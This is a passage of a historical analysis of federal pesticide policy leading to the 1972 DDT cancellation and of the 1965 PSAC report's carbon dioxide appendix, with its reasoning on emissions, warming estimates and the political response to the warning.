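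The President's Science Advisory Committee had wanted tests of people's brains, livers and reproductive organs, and of breast milk, but the program sampled only human fat. It also left out air, which was still too difficult to measure. By 1969 the program provided adequate information about people and their food, but it could detect changes in only some parts of the wider environment.

The administration also asked Congress for more research money. The request, in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Agriculture Appropriations for 1965* (1964), would have given the department another $29 million for work on pesticides, for a total of $69 million. The budget director, Kermit Gordon, wrote that the program came out of the secretary of agriculture's study of the PSAC report and aimed to reduce and eventually eliminate the need for hazardous chemicals in farming. The proposal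 went to a subcommittee under Representative Jamie Whitten of Mississippi, a defender of pesticides.

Nearly all of the new money was for research and education. Only $700,000, about 2 percent, was for the budget line that covered pest control programs and pesticide regulation. The department wanted $4.2 million for research on insect diseases, sterile males, attractants and similar methods. It cited recent successes, including experiments on the Pacific island of Rota, where releases of sterile males had shown that eradicating two species of fruit fly was feasible. It also cited a fire ant bait that needed only a seventh of an ounce of insecticide per acre, though the insecticide was mirex, itself a persistent chlorinated hydrocarbon. The department admitted that it had had only "limited opportunities" to study how its own spraying affected the environment, and it asked for money to monitor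 those effects.

The same package included $800,000 for the Public Health Service to find out what was killing large numbers of fish in the lower Mississippi. The service planned to set up survey stations and analyze samples in laboratories, and Gordon said the results would also help protect drinking water. The request came 14 months after the panel had recommended a monitoring network and 16 months before the departments approved one. If the survey found that a pesticide was killing the fish, the secretary of agriculture could immediately suspend its registration as an imminent hazard, a power Congress had given him only that May.

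### The cancellation of DDT

Neither the 1964 law nor the new research program required farmers to use less DDT. The panel had hoped federal agencies would begin by restricting their own use. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), the Department of Agriculture began phasing out DDT in its own programs in 1958, well before the panel met. It cut the area it sprayed from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967. In 1964 the secretary of the interior told his department to avoid chlorinated hydrocarbons on its lands unless there was no substitute.

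The Department of Agriculture was slower to restrict other people's use of pesticides. Between November 1967 and April 1969, it canceled DDT's registrations for use against houseflies and roaches, in milk rooms, and on cabbage, lettuce and the foliage of more than 17 other crops. The first cancellations came four and a half years after the panel's report. In 1967 the Environmental Defense Fund, the National Audubon Society and other groups also began going to court more often to restrict DDT locally and nationally.

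Two more expert groups reported in 1969, a National Research Council committee working for the Department of Agriculture and a commission that the food scientist Emil Mrak chaired for the secretary of health, education, and welfare. EPA lists their reports with PSAC's from 1963 and 1965 and says all four recommended an orderly phase-out of DDT over a limited period. That overstates the 1963 report, which proposed no time limit.

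In November 1969 the department moved to cancel DDT's registrations for tobacco, shade trees, aquatic areas, and homes and gardens. In August 1970 it canceled those for 50 food crops and for cattle, sheep, goats and pigs. But it did not act against the use of DDT on cotton, which accounted for more than 80 percent of the DDT that Americans used between 1970 and 1972.

Enforcement was also weak. In an article about the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, The New Republic reported that the government had 32 inspectors for the whole country and could fine companies only $1,000 for shipping banned pesticides across state lines. Federal law did not cover the shops that sold these pesticides or the people who bought them.

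The EPA took over most federal pesticide regulation on 2 December 1970, a bigger change than the panel had proposed. The new agency handled both registrations and residue tolerances, and it had no duty to promote agriculture.

The next month, under a court order that the Environmental Defense Fund had won, EPA issued notices that it intended to cancel all remaining registrations of DDT. In March 1971 it also issued cancellation notices for TDE, the chemical that had killed the grebes at Clear Lake. But the EPA administrator, William Ruckelshaus, declined to suspend DDT because he saw no evidence of an imminent hazard. Companies could therefore keep selling DDT while they used the appeals Congress had created in 1964.

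Montrose Chemical, the only company still making DDT, asked for a scientific advisory committee. Then 31 companies that mixed DDT into finished products asked for a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972. It included testimony from 125 expert witnesses and produced 9,312 pages of transcript. On 14 June 1972, almost two years after the first notices, Ruckelshaus canceled the remaining crop uses of DDT, effective 31 December.

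Much of his reasoning would have been familiar to the 1963 panel: DDT persisted, traveled, built up in food chains and harmed wildlife, and farmers had less damaging alternatives. But the case against DDT had grown stronger during the nine-year delay. Researchers had shown that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thinned the shells of birds' eggs so that fewer chicks survived. They had also found that DDT caused tumors in mice, whereas the panel had known only of a study in rats that found none.

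The order still allowed exports and uses for public health and quarantine. It gave farmers six months to switch to other chemicals, many of which were organic phosphates and much more dangerous to handle. EPA and the Department of Agriculture responded with Project Safeguard, which taught people how to use the substitutes.

The manufacturers appealed to have the order overturned, and the Environmental Defense Fund appealed to have it cover the remaining uses. A federal appeals court upheld the order in December 1973.

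Congress had meanwhile passed a much broader pesticide law on 21 October 1972. It explicitly protected the environment as well as public health, and it made it illegal to use a pesticide in ways the label did not allow. This closed the gap the panel had pointed out in the control of pesticides after sale. Ruckelshaus had already made the main decision on DDT under the old law.

EPA could also make exceptions in emergencies. In 1974 it let the Forest Service spray DDT against an outbreak of tussock moths in the Northwest, but in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton. By then the House Appropriations Committee had asked the agency to review its whole 1972 decision on DDT. EPA's *DDT* (1975) reviewed nearly 500 newer articles on fish and wildlife and concluded that none of the new data contradicted the 1972 findings. The agency was judging its own decision,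 although the appeals court had already found that substantial evidence supported it.

### Did the report reduce the use of DDT?

American use of DDT peaked four years before the panel reported. Most of the figures below come from the USDA Economic Research Service's *DDT Used in Farm Production* (1969), and the last row comes from the EPA.

| Crop year, ending 30 September | US use (million pounds) | Exports (million pounds) |
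|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| 1958–59 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| 1959–60 | 70.1 | 86.6 |
| 1960–61 | 64.1 | 103.7 |
| 1961–62 | 67.2 | 106.9 |
| 1962–63 | 61.2 | 113.8 |
| 1963–64 | 50.5 | 77.2 |
| 1964–65 | 53.0 | 99.0 |
| 1965–66 | 46.7 | 94.9 |
| 1966–67 | 40.3 | 80.2 |
| Early 1970s | just under 12 | 35 (in 1972) |

DDT use fell by 22 percent between 1958–59 and 1962–63. The report appeared more than halfway through 1962–63, so it can have caused very little of that drop. EPA gives four reasons for the whole decline after 1959: insects became resistant, better pesticides appeared, the public grew worried and governments imposed restrictions. The first two would have reduced DDT use even if PSAC had never studied it.

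Measuring from the peak year exaggerates the early decline, however, because use in 1958–59 was unusually high. Three-year averages are probably fairer. Average use was 71.8 million pounds in the three years to 1960, 64.2 million in the three years to 1963 and 50.1 million in the three years to 1966. On this measure, use fell by 11 percent before the report and by 22 percent after it.

The report should not get credit for all of the difference, because these figures cannot separate its effect from that of *Silent Spring*, which came out only eight months earlier. Farmers also used 5 million pounds less DDT in 1966 than in 1964, and cotton growers accounted for 4.4 million pounds of the reduction. They had planted about 30 percent less cotton and used more DDT per acre than before, so their reduction does not look like a response to a warning.

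The panel's proposed first step could not have changed the total much either. The Department of Agriculture's programs used about 9.5 million pounds of DDT between 1945 and 1958, less than the country used in two months at the 1957–58 rate.

DDT use fell fastest after 1966–67, dropping about 70 percent in roughly five years while the department was canceling registrations and environmental groups were suing. By the time EPA's order took effect, use was already about 85 percent below its peak. I think the report therefore influenced DDT use mostly indirectly, through the 1964 law and the later expert reports, rather than by quickly changing what farmers did.

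Residues in people fell too. The panel had reported 12 ppm in human fat. EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975) puts the level at nearly 8.0 ppm in 1971 and 5.9 ppm in 1973. The comparison is rough because the surveys may have sampled different groups, but most of the decline seems to have come before the ban.

Pesticide use as a whole increased. Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, notes that farm use had doubled by 1994 even though DDT and several other potent pesticides were gone. The panel had expected farmers to keep using pesticides, so the growth did not contradict its advice, but the growth made the quality of federal safety reviews more important.

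### Persistent pesticides and federal review today

Those reviews were slow. Gray (1989), a lawyer at EPA, described heavy criticism of the agency for taking so long to update the data behind old registrations and reassess the products' safety. In October 1988, President Ronald Reagan signed a law to speed up the work, 25 years after the panel asked for a recheck of the toxicity data on older pesticides.

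By 2025, the ban on farm use of DDT was more than half a century old, and EPA had long since banned or severely restricted dieldrin, aldrin, endrin, chlordane and heptachlor. Some persistent pesticides stayed in use much longer. EPA scheduled a six-year phase-out of pentachlorophenol, a cancer-causing preservative for wooden utility poles, to end in February 2027. In an essay from earlier in the 2020s, Brookings counted about 60 pesticides that manufacturers had withdrawn voluntarily over two decades, and only five that EPA had removed on its own. Brookings largely blamed the law, which requires the agency to explore alternatives to a cancellation and consider the effects on the farm economy. Under the panel's 1963 proposal, reasonable doubt about a pesticide's safety could have been enough to restrict it.

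## The 1965 report and its calculation of rising carbon dioxide

*Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* covered nearly every kind of pollution in the United States, as well as global problems such as lead in the oceans. The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the study to a panel under John Tukey, a mathematician at Princeton University and Bell Telephone Laboratories. The panel worked for 15 months and produced a 317-page report with more than 100 recommendations. Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President in Response to Science Advisory Committee Report*, took the number of recommendations as evidence that there was "much to be done".

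Tukey's panel had closer ties to government and industry than the 1963 pesticide panel did. Three of its fourteen members held posts in the departments of Agriculture, the Interior, or Health, Education, and Welfare during part of the study. Another, Louis Roddis, was president of the Pennsylvania Electric Company, but he worked on the subpanels for solid waste and for monitoring, not the one for carbon dioxide.

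Carbon dioxide took up little of the report. The panel's 38-page main text mentioned it in passing in the introduction and gave it one paragraph on page 9. The evidence was in Appendix Y4, a 23-page subpanel report. The subpanel report on pest control was almost three times as long.

Hudson's *60 years ago today, the first US government report* reprints the four-sentence paragraph on page 9 in full. The panel wrote that burning coal, oil and natural gas was adding 6 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year to the atmosphere, and that by 2000 the air would contain about 25 percent more carbon dioxide "than at present". It warned that this could cause marked changes in climate that local or even national efforts could not control, and that deliberate changes to other processes that affect the climate might then become very important.

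Roger Revelle, an oceanographer and then director of Harvard's Center for Population Studies, chaired the carbon dioxide subpanel and was its only member who also sat on Tukey's panel. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography measured carbon dioxide in the air. Wallace Broecker of Columbia University and Harmon Craig of the University of California had both studied how carbon moves between the air and the sea. The fifth member, Joseph Smagorinsky, came from the Weather Bureau, which was developing a computer model of the atmosphere. The appendix was much firmer about where carbon goes, on which four of the five members were experts, than about its effect on the weather, on which only Smagorinsky was.

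### Carbon dioxide science before 1965

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius each proposed around 1900 that changes in carbon dioxide could change the climate. For the next half century, nobody could measure the gas accurately enough to tell whether it was increasing. Most scientists also believed that the ocean would absorb nearly all the carbon dioxide people released.

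In a 1957 paper on the ocean's role, Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess suggested that humanity had unintentionally begun a huge experiment. The subpanel repeated the idea in 1965, writing of "a vast geophysical experiment". Revelle had warned US senators in 1956 that carbon dioxide might change the climate, and he hired Keeling to measure the gas. Keeling's readings at Mauna Loa, a mountain in Hawaii, were roughly 315 ppm and rising in the late 1950s, according to DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech* (2018).

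PSAC had come across the carbon dioxide problem by September 1962, before it reported on pesticides. A paper from its international science panel discussed large-scale experiments that might affect the environment. Hudson recounts that the paper gave carbon dioxide as an example of actions that are individually small but could be serious together. Its other category was nuclear tests.

On 12 March 1963 the Conservation Foundation held a one-day meeting on carbon dioxide in New York, which Revelle and Keeling attended. The foundation warned in its report on the meeting that carbon dioxide might double during the next century, which could warm the world by 4°C (Appell 2015, *Special Message to the Congress on Conservation and Restoration of Natural Beauty*, drawing on the historian Spencer Weart's work).

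Revelle raised the subject again in 1964, in another of Johnson's advisory groups. In February 1965, Johnson told Congress that his generation had altered the atmosphere "on a global scale", partly through a steady increase in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Appell traces these remarks to the PSAC report, but the report came out nine months later. Hudson thinks Revelle wrote them, which fits the dates better.

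On 30 July Donald Hornig, the special assistant, wrote to Joseph Califano, Johnson's chief domestic adviser, that a big study of pollution was under way and that one PSAC subpanel was looking at the "greenhouse" effect. Hornig said that the panel would meet at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in August and that he expected a draft in the fall (DeSmog, 2024).

The most important measurements in Revelle's chapter were quite new. They ran through 1963, and the two papers describing them were still in manuscript when the subpanel wrote. The political scientists David Hart and David Victor, whom Hudson quotes, argue however that no new scientific evidence lay behind the chapter and that Revelle simply used a chance to bring an old concern to policymakers. They are probably right about the opportunity.

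### How much of the gas stayed in the air

To predict future carbon dioxide levels, the subpanel first had to know what share of emissions stayed in the air, which scientists now call the airborne fraction. To calculate it, the subpanel needed to know how much carbon dioxide people had released and how much the amount in the air had risen.

The first came from United Nations statistics on fuel production. The world mined 1,805 million tonnes of coal in 1962, for example, and the subpanel assumed that 75 percent of this was carbon. A carbon atom has a weight of 12 and a carbon dioxide molecule a weight of 44, so burning the coal gave:

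1,805 million tonnes × 0.75 × 44/12 ≈ 5.0 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide

Lignite, a low-grade coal, added 1.5 billion tonnes, oil and other liquid fuels 3.9 billion and natural gas 1.1 billion, for a total of 11.5 billion. The total for 1958 through 1962 was 53 billion tonnes. The President's Science Advisory Committee's subpanel estimated that the atmosphere had contained 2,350 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1950. The five years of burning had therefore released 2.25 percent of that amount, or 0.45 percent a year.

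The second number came from Keeling and his colleagues, who had measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and the South Pole, far from factories, cities and other sources that could distort the readings. They took about 15,000 measurements in five years, each accurate to about 0.1 ppm. Since the concentration was rising by about 0.7 ppm a year, they could detect the increase over a single year, which nobody had been able to do before. From 1958 through 1963 it rose by 1.36 percent, an average of 0.23 percent a year.

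Dividing one rate by the other gives the airborne fraction:

0.23 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.51

About half of the carbon dioxide from fuel had stayed in the air. This probably also explains the figure of 6 billion tons a year on page 9, which is about half of what the world released in 1962.

The weakness of this result was that the subpanel applied a fraction based on about five years of data to the whole period from 1860 to 2000. It acknowledged that older measurements were too poor to show whether the fraction had been constant. If the fraction had been constant, the air in 1960 contained about 7 percent more carbon dioxide than in the middle of the nineteenth century.

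### The carbon-14 check

Keeling's measurements showed that the gas was increasing, but not where the other half went or whether fuel was the only source. To investigate these questions, the subpanel used carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Half of any quantity of carbon-14 decays in about six thousand years. Coal and oil have been underground for millions of years and contain none, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. Suess had discovered this dilution by comparing recent tree rings with rings from the nineteenth century.

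By 1950 people had released fossil carbon dioxide equal to about 10 percent of the amount in the air. If all of it had stayed there, and the air had exchanged no carbon with anything else, the proportion of carbon-14 would have fallen by about 9 percent. Tree rings showed a fall of only 1 to 2 percent. The fossil carbon must have mixed with a much larger pool of carbon, which included plants, soils and the upper ocean as well as the air. The size of that pool follows from a simple division:

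- 10 percent ÷ 2 percent = 5 times the carbon in the air
- 10 percent ÷ 1 percent = 10 times the carbon in the air

The subpanel considered a 2 percent fall more likely, so the whole pool, including the air, would hold five times as much carbon as the air alone. If plants and soils held as much carbon as the air, the part of the ocean that exchanges carbon with the air would hold three times as much. This corresponds to a layer of water about 200 metres deep, which was a reasonable estimate of how much of the sea mixes with the air over several decades.

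This layer absorbs less than its size suggests, because the chemistry of seawater limits how much extra carbon dioxide it can hold. When the amount in the air rises by 12.5 percent, the amount in the water rises by only 1 percent. In this example, the ocean would take up 12 percent of emissions, plants and soils would take up 38 percent, and 50 percent would stay in the air. The subpanel put the ocean's share at about 15 percent and thought this was perhaps its most striking result. It expected the ocean to absorb most of the gas, but only over hundreds or thousands of years.

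The subpanel used the same equations to test for other sources of carbon dioxide. If something else had released half as much carbon dioxide as fuel did, plants and soils would have had to absorb the extra gas and grow by about 9 percent. The subpanel argued that scientists would probably have observed this growth, but had not. I find this unconvincing, because the equations implied growth of about 4 percent even if fuel was the only source, and scientists had not observed that either. The proportion of carbon-14 also varies naturally by 1 or 2 percent from century to century, as much as the change the subpanel was trying to explain.

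The subpanel made a better argument by examining the other possible sources separately. Volcanoes released only about 1 percent as much carbon dioxide as burning fuel did, and cement making and other uses of limestone together released about the same amount. Farmers had enlarged the world's cultivated land by about half since the mid-nineteenth century, and the exposed soil could have released carbon dioxide equal to almost 5 percent of the amount in the air, but over a whole century. Changes in the deep ocean could also have had a large effect, but there was no evidence of any. The subpanel concluded "with fair assurance" that fuel was now the only significant source.

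### Why the subpanel chose 25 percent

Future carbon dioxide also depended on how much fuel people would burn, so the subpanel calculated three cases. The totals below include all the carbon dioxide released since 1860, which came to almost 14 percent by 1959.

| Growth in fuel use after 1959 | Total released by 2000, as a share of the carbon dioxide in the air in 1950 | Rise if half stays in the air |
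|---|---|---|
| None | 28 percent | 14 percent |
| 3.2 percent a year, the average for the previous hundred years | 42 percent | 21 percent |
| 5 percent a year, the average from 1954 to 1962 | Almost 60 percent | 30 percent |

These results look slightly too low. The President's Science Advisory Committee's subpanel said the first case held fuel use at its 1959 level, when emissions were 0.44 percent of the carbon dioxide in the air. Forty years at that rate would add almost 18 percent, but the subpanel added only 14 percent, apparently because it used the average for the 1950s. If all three cases start from the actual emissions of 1959, the rises are about 16, 25 and 35 percent.

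The subpanel adopted a rise of about 25 percent "for convenience" in its estimates of warming, without choosing among its cases. The figure came from a 1956 United Nations projection of the world's energy needs in 2000, assuming that half the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. In its conclusions, the subpanel wrote that the increase "will be close to 25%", without repeating the range of 14 to 30 percent. Tukey's panel did not give the range on page 9 either. A reader of the main text would have seen a fairly confident forecast and could not have known that it depended on an assumption about fuel use.

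The main text also changed the starting point for the 25 percent increase. In the appendix, the increase was relative to the nineteenth-century level, but on page 9 the panel wrote "than at present", and the White House used the same words in its summary. Skeptical Science calculates that 25 percent above the preindustrial level is about 350 ppm, whereas 25 percent above the 1965 level of 320 ppm would be 400 ppm. The actual level in 2000 was about 370 ppm. If the rise began in the nineteenth century, some of the resulting warming should have appeared before 1965, but a reader of page 9 would have expected all of it to come later.

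The subpanel also estimated the effect of burning all recoverable fossil fuel. Known reserves would release 3.36 times as much carbon dioxide as the air contained in 1950, three quarters of it from coal and lignite. If half stayed in the air, the level would rise by nearly 170 percent, which the subpanel's conclusions rounded up to "nearly a 200% increase". At the then-current rate of growth in fuel use, the world could come close to burning all these reserves within 150 years.

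### How much warming

The subpanel based its estimate of warming on a 1963 paper by the German meteorologist Fritz Möller. He had calculated how much radiation the ground gains and loses, assuming a temperature of 15°C, a relative humidity of 75 percent and a sky half covered by cloud. The subpanel worked out from his figures that 25 percent more carbon dioxide could warm the air near the ground by between 0.6°C and 4°C.

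The range was this wide because of water vapor, which also absorbs infrared radiation. The lower figure applies if the weight of water in the air stays the same as the air warms, and the higher one applies if relative humidity stays the same. Warm air can hold more water than cool air, so at constant relative humidity the amount of water vapor rises with the temperature and causes further warming. The subpanel did not say which assumption was more realistic.

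It added that a doubling of carbon dioxide would have about three times the effect, which works out at roughly 2°C to 12°C. The 4°C from the Conservation Foundation's meeting was toward the lower end of this range.

The subpanel thought Möller's results were probably too high. Much of the heat that leaves the ground travels upward in rising air, or in water that evaporates at the surface and condenses higher up, and Möller had acknowledged that he could not include these processes. Syukuro Manabe of the Weather Bureau had recently built models that included rising air. In these models, the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere kept the ground at middle latitudes about 10°C warmer than it would be with none. With water vapor held constant, they also gave slightly less warming than Möller had found. This suggested that even 0.6°C was a little high for that case, but the subpanel did not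 give a corrected range.

Near the equator, the air contains more than ten times as much water vapor as carbon dioxide by volume, but at high latitudes only about twice as much. Extra carbon dioxide would therefore have different effects in different places and seasons, which could change the winds. The President's Science Advisory Committee's subpanel thought that predicting these changes would require a model that combined radiation with the movement of the whole atmosphere, not just a better model of a single column of air. It hoped to have one within about two years. Until then, it wrote, "we cannot make a useful prediction" of how large the climatic effects would be or what form they would take.

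### The temperature record

The subpanel also looked for warming that had already happened. The English meteorologist G. S. Callendar had argued in the 1930s and 1940s that carbon dioxide rose by at least 10 percent between 1850 and 1940, and that this explained why northern Europe and North America had become warmer. The subpanel accepted that the climate had warmed. J. Murray Mitchell of the Weather Bureau had found that the world warmed by about 0.5°C between 1885 and 1940, and that winters between 40 and 70 degrees north warmed by 1.6°C. But the subpanel calculated that burning fuel had raised carbon dioxide by only 4 percent before 1940, which it thought was probably too little to explain the warming.

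This conclusion depended on how sensitive the climate was to carbon dioxide. If a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide causes 0.6°C to 4°C of warming, then a 4 percent rise proportionally causes about 0.1°C to 0.6°C. At the top of that range, carbon dioxide could have explained all the warming Mitchell found. The subpanel did not make this comparison. Its doubt about Callendar's explanation therefore also suggests that it did not take the 4°C figure very seriously.

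The years after 1940 fit the prediction less well. More than 40 percent of all the carbon dioxide from fuel since 1860 entered the air between 1940 and 1960, but the average world temperature fell by about 0.1°C. The subpanel concluded that climatic "noise" from other processes had at least partly hidden any effect of carbon dioxide. This explanation was reasonable, because Möller's lower figure implied only about 0.1°C of warming over those twenty years, which natural changes could easily have outweighed. But it also meant that in 1965 the temperature record could neither confirm nor rule out the prediction.

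### What "almost certainly" referred to

The strongest statement about climate in the appendix concerned the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins about ten kilometres up. The subpanel wrote that the extra carbon dioxide by 2000 "may be sufficient to produce measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate" and "will almost certainly cause significant changes" in the temperature and other properties of the stratosphere. It expected the stratosphere to cool. In Manabe's models, a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide lowered the temperature by perhaps 2°C at a height of 30 kilometres and by 4°C at 40 kilometres.

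The difference in confidence had a sound physical basis. The stratosphere is so dry that carbon dioxide is perhaps 50 times as plentiful there as water vapor, so the uncertainty about humidity hardly matters. Extra carbon dioxide at that height also radiates more heat away to space. Near the ground, the subpanel had to account for water vapor, rising air and changing winds together.

The appendix therefore does not say that climate change at the surface was almost certain. Tukey's panel was similarly cautious about the surface on page 9, where it wrote that marked changes in climate "could occur".

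### Melting ice and rising seas

Some scientists had suggested that warming might melt the Antarctic ice cap catastrophically fast. The subpanel tested this by comparing the heat needed to melt the ice with the heat that might be available.

It took the ice cap as 14 million square kilometres in area and about 3 kilometres thick, which would take 4 × 10²⁴ calories to melt. Winds and ocean currents carried about 10²² calories a year toward the pole across latitude 70°. If stronger winds increased this flow by 10 percent, and all the extra heat went into melting ice, then:

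4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²¹ = 4,000 years

The second calculation used the extra heat that carbon dioxide might trap over the whole planet. The subpanel thought that the radiation balance could change by 2 percent by 2000, which would come to 2 × 10²² calories a year. If half of this somehow went into melting Antarctic ice, then:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²² = 400 years

Both calculations made generous assumptions. The subpanel gave no reason to think that half of the world's extra heat would collect in Antarctica, so 400 years is better read as a lower limit than a forecast.

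The subpanel estimated that melting the whole ice cap would raise the sea by 400 feet. It then supposed that the melting took 1,000 years, a round number between its two results. At that pace the sea would rise 4 feet every ten years, about a hundred times the rate at the time. The calculation made sudden flooding look very unlikely, but it also showed that a melt lasting many centuries could flood coastlines within a human lifetime.

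The other effects the subpanel discussed were milder, and some were welcome. Surface water in the North Atlantic had warmed by 1°C to 2°C between 1880 and 1940, and the cod fishery around Greenland had grown greatly as a result. Extra carbon dioxide could help plants grow where they had enough water, light and nutrients, though in most places a shortage of nutrients probably limited growth more. Lakes and rivers would become more acidic by about 0.1 pH units, which the subpanel expected to make no real difference to most plants. It did not discuss whether the sea would become more acidic.

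### Measurement, models and reflective particles

The subpanel mostly asked for research. It wanted the Weather Bureau and its partners to keep measuring carbon dioxide precisely for at least several decades. It also called for more studies of how the oceans and living things absorb and release the gas, and for worldwide monitoring of temperatures at different heights in the stratosphere. These measurements would test the predictions of the new computer models, which the subpanel expected to be useful "within the next 2 or 3 years".

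The monitoring requests were well chosen. The subpanel had found that surface temperatures were too variable to show an effect yet, so it asked for measurements in the stratosphere, where it was most confident of finding one. A longer record of carbon dioxide would also show whether the airborne fraction stayed at one half.

The subpanel's only proposal for dealing with harmful warming was to change the climate deliberately in the opposite direction. It suggested scattering very small reflective particles over large areas of ocean, so that more sunlight would return to space. The particles would have to float near the surface and be bright enough to work even when they covered only part of the water. The subpanel guessed that enough particles to partly cover a square mile would cost about $100, and that changing the earth's reflectivity by 1 percent would cost about $500 million a year:

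$500 million ÷ $100 per square mile = 5 million square miles

This area is larger than the United States and is about a fortieth of the earth's surface. The subpanel wanted to use tropical waters, where sunlight is strongest, and thought the particles might also help prevent hurricanes. It wrote that costs on this scale "do not seem excessive" given how important climate is.

The estimate was very rough, and the subpanel published no calculation behind the $100. It did not discuss what the particles would do to fish, plankton or seabirds, although another of Tukey's subpanels was writing about the effects of pollutants on living things. It also did not ask which government would have the right to change the climate for all the others. But it recommended only that scientists explore the idea thoroughly.

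The subpanel mentioned high clouds as another possible tool. Manabe and his colleague Robert Strickler had found that thin cirrus clouds more than five miles up tend to warm the air near the ground. Aircraft or rockets could presumably create such clouds by releasing particles for ice to form on. Since more cirrus would add to the warming, the subpanel suggested using it to change atmospheric circulation in ways that might offset the effects of carbon dioxide, but did not explain how this would work.

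### No proposal to burn less fuel

The President's Science Advisory Committee's subpanel treated fuel use as something to predict. Neither the subpanel nor the paragraph on page 9 proposed that people burn less coal, oil or gas to protect the climate. The subpanel calculated what would happen if fuel use stopped growing after 1959, but only as the low end of a range, and did not ask how a government might achieve that or what it would cost. The pesticide panel had been bolder two years earlier, when it made eliminating persistent pesticides a goal.

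Other parts of the 1965 report contained ideas that could have reduced emissions. According to the White House summary accompanying Johnson's statement, the panel thought that nobody had a right to pollute and that the government should use economic incentives, including special taxes on polluters. The panel had defined pollution broadly enough to include carbon dioxide, which the subpanel's chapter called "the invisible pollutant". A tax on all pollution would therefore have made fossil fuels more expensive. But the summary did not connect the tax to carbon dioxide, and Revelle's subpanel did not mention taxes.

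The panel also wrote that pollution from internal combustion engines was growing so fast that a nonpolluting way to power cars, buses and trucks was "likely to become a national necessity". DeSmog reports that Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, quoted this passage to an oil industry meeting that year. The White House summary linked car exhaust to smog. An engine that burned gasoline more cleanly would have cured much of the smog but still released carbon dioxide. An engine that ran without gasoline would have reduced carbon dioxide as well, provided that its energy did not come from coal or another fossil fuel.

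## What followed the carbon dioxide warning, 1965 to 1979

Johnson mentioned carbon dioxide in public nine months before the report came out, in his message to Congress on natural beauty of 8 February 1965. His single sentence on the subject came almost word for word from scientists advising him. The Task Force on Environmental Pollution (1964) had written the previous November of "a growing outpouring of carbon dioxide from the burning of fossil fuels". John Tukey chaired the task force and Roger Revelle was a member. In a memo to the president that January, Hornig (1965) explained that the task force was also a PSAC panel and would go on working as one. He listed twelve topics it was considering, among them carbon dioxide, junk cars and the clouds that supersonic aircraft might form. The warnings in the February message and the November report therefore came from the same group.

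Johnson proposed nothing about carbon dioxide in the message. He asked Congress to let the secretary of health, education, and welfare investigate air pollution problems before they happened, which might have covered the gas, and he promised talks with carmakers about exhaust. Most of the message was about parks, rivers, roadsides and junkyards. *A 50th anniversary few remember* (Lavelle, 2015) describes a telephone call three days before the message, in which Johnson asked Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers' union, to help win over a senator who opposed spending highway money on scenery. Johnson argued that prettier roads would get families out driving, "and we'll make more automobiles". According to Weather Underground (2015), hardly anyone noticed the sentence on carbon dioxide.

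### Johnson's request to the departments

In his foreword to the President's Science Advisory Committee's November report, Johnson asked "the appropriate Departments and Agencies" to consider the recommendations and report to him on how to deal with the problems, but he named no department and set no date. Officials could work out whom he meant for sewage or farm waste, but this was harder for carbon dioxide because, as Tukey's panel had pointed out, no agency was responsible for the average condition of the environment.

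No department seems to have reported back on carbon dioxide. The American Institute of Physics' long history of federal climate research mentions no reply, and neither does Hudson in his account of the report's consequences, though an agency's files could still contain one. Hudson quotes David Hart and David Victor's judgment that the report "seems to have made little substantive impression on policymakers". Their one exception is Leland Haworth, director of the National Science Foundation, who raised the concern in testimony to Congress and in the introduction to his agency's 1966 annual report.

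Johnson did use other parts of the report. On 17 November 1965, eleven days after releasing it, he signed an order on water pollution from federal activities. In his *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Measures To Preserve America's Natural Heritage*, Johnson (1966) quoted Tukey's panel at the start of a long passage on dirty rivers. He asked for $50 million to begin cleaning whole river basins and more than $20 million for pollution research. On air pollution, he pointed to new exhaust standards for 1968 cars and said he was sending Congress proposals for more research and more help to the states. He did not mention carbon dioxide there. Water pollution already had an agency, a grant program and a law from the year before, so Johnson could act on that advice by asking to expand existing measures.

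### What the newspapers reported

The White House release listed pollution taxes near the top of its findings, then carbon dioxide in the same item as smog from car exhaust. Newspapers followed this order. On Sunday 7 November, The Forum of Fargo, North Dakota, ran a front-page story headed "LBJ Panel urges Tax on Pollution and Junked Autos", and The Washington Post published a similar editorial.

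A few newspapers focused on the climate warning. The Press-Tribune of Roseville, California, reported on 12 November that some scientists feared a "hot-house effect" that would melt the polar ice and flood coastal cities. Five days later, Philip Meyer wrote in The Record of Hackensack, New Jersey, that children then alive could choke in a world of stifling heat and violent storms. He called this a simple projection from two undisputed facts: people were adding huge amounts of carbon dioxide to the air, and carbon dioxide traps heat. Both facts were correct, but they did not imply violent storms, and Revelle's subpanel had declined to predict what form the changes in climate would take.

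Frank Ikard passed the warning on to oil executives within days, and science writers were still using the report in the summer of 1966. Its figure of a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 lasted longer than the rest of the report, appearing in books and magazine articles for the remainder of the decade.

### The National Academy of Sciences in 1966

Scientists at the Conservation Foundation's 1963 meeting on carbon dioxide had asked mainly for the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on changes in the atmosphere. In 1966, at the government's request, the Academy reported on how people might be altering the climate. But it assigned the report to its Panel on Weather and Climate Modification, and officials were more interested in rainmaking than in any other kind of modification. By the early 1970s the National Science Foundation was spending almost as much on changing the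 weather as on all other atmospheric science.

The Academy's panel was calmer than PSAC had been. Physics Today's *Climate change impacts* (2015) quotes the panel's warning against "dire predictions of drastic climatic changes". Revelle's subpanel had thought measurable and perhaps marked changes might come by 2000, while the Academy's panel expected nothing extraordinary until well into the twenty-first century. It also took comfort from the geological record, in which natural temperature swings had been as large as any the greenhouse effect might cause. The panel said these swings "did not stop the steady evolution of civilization".

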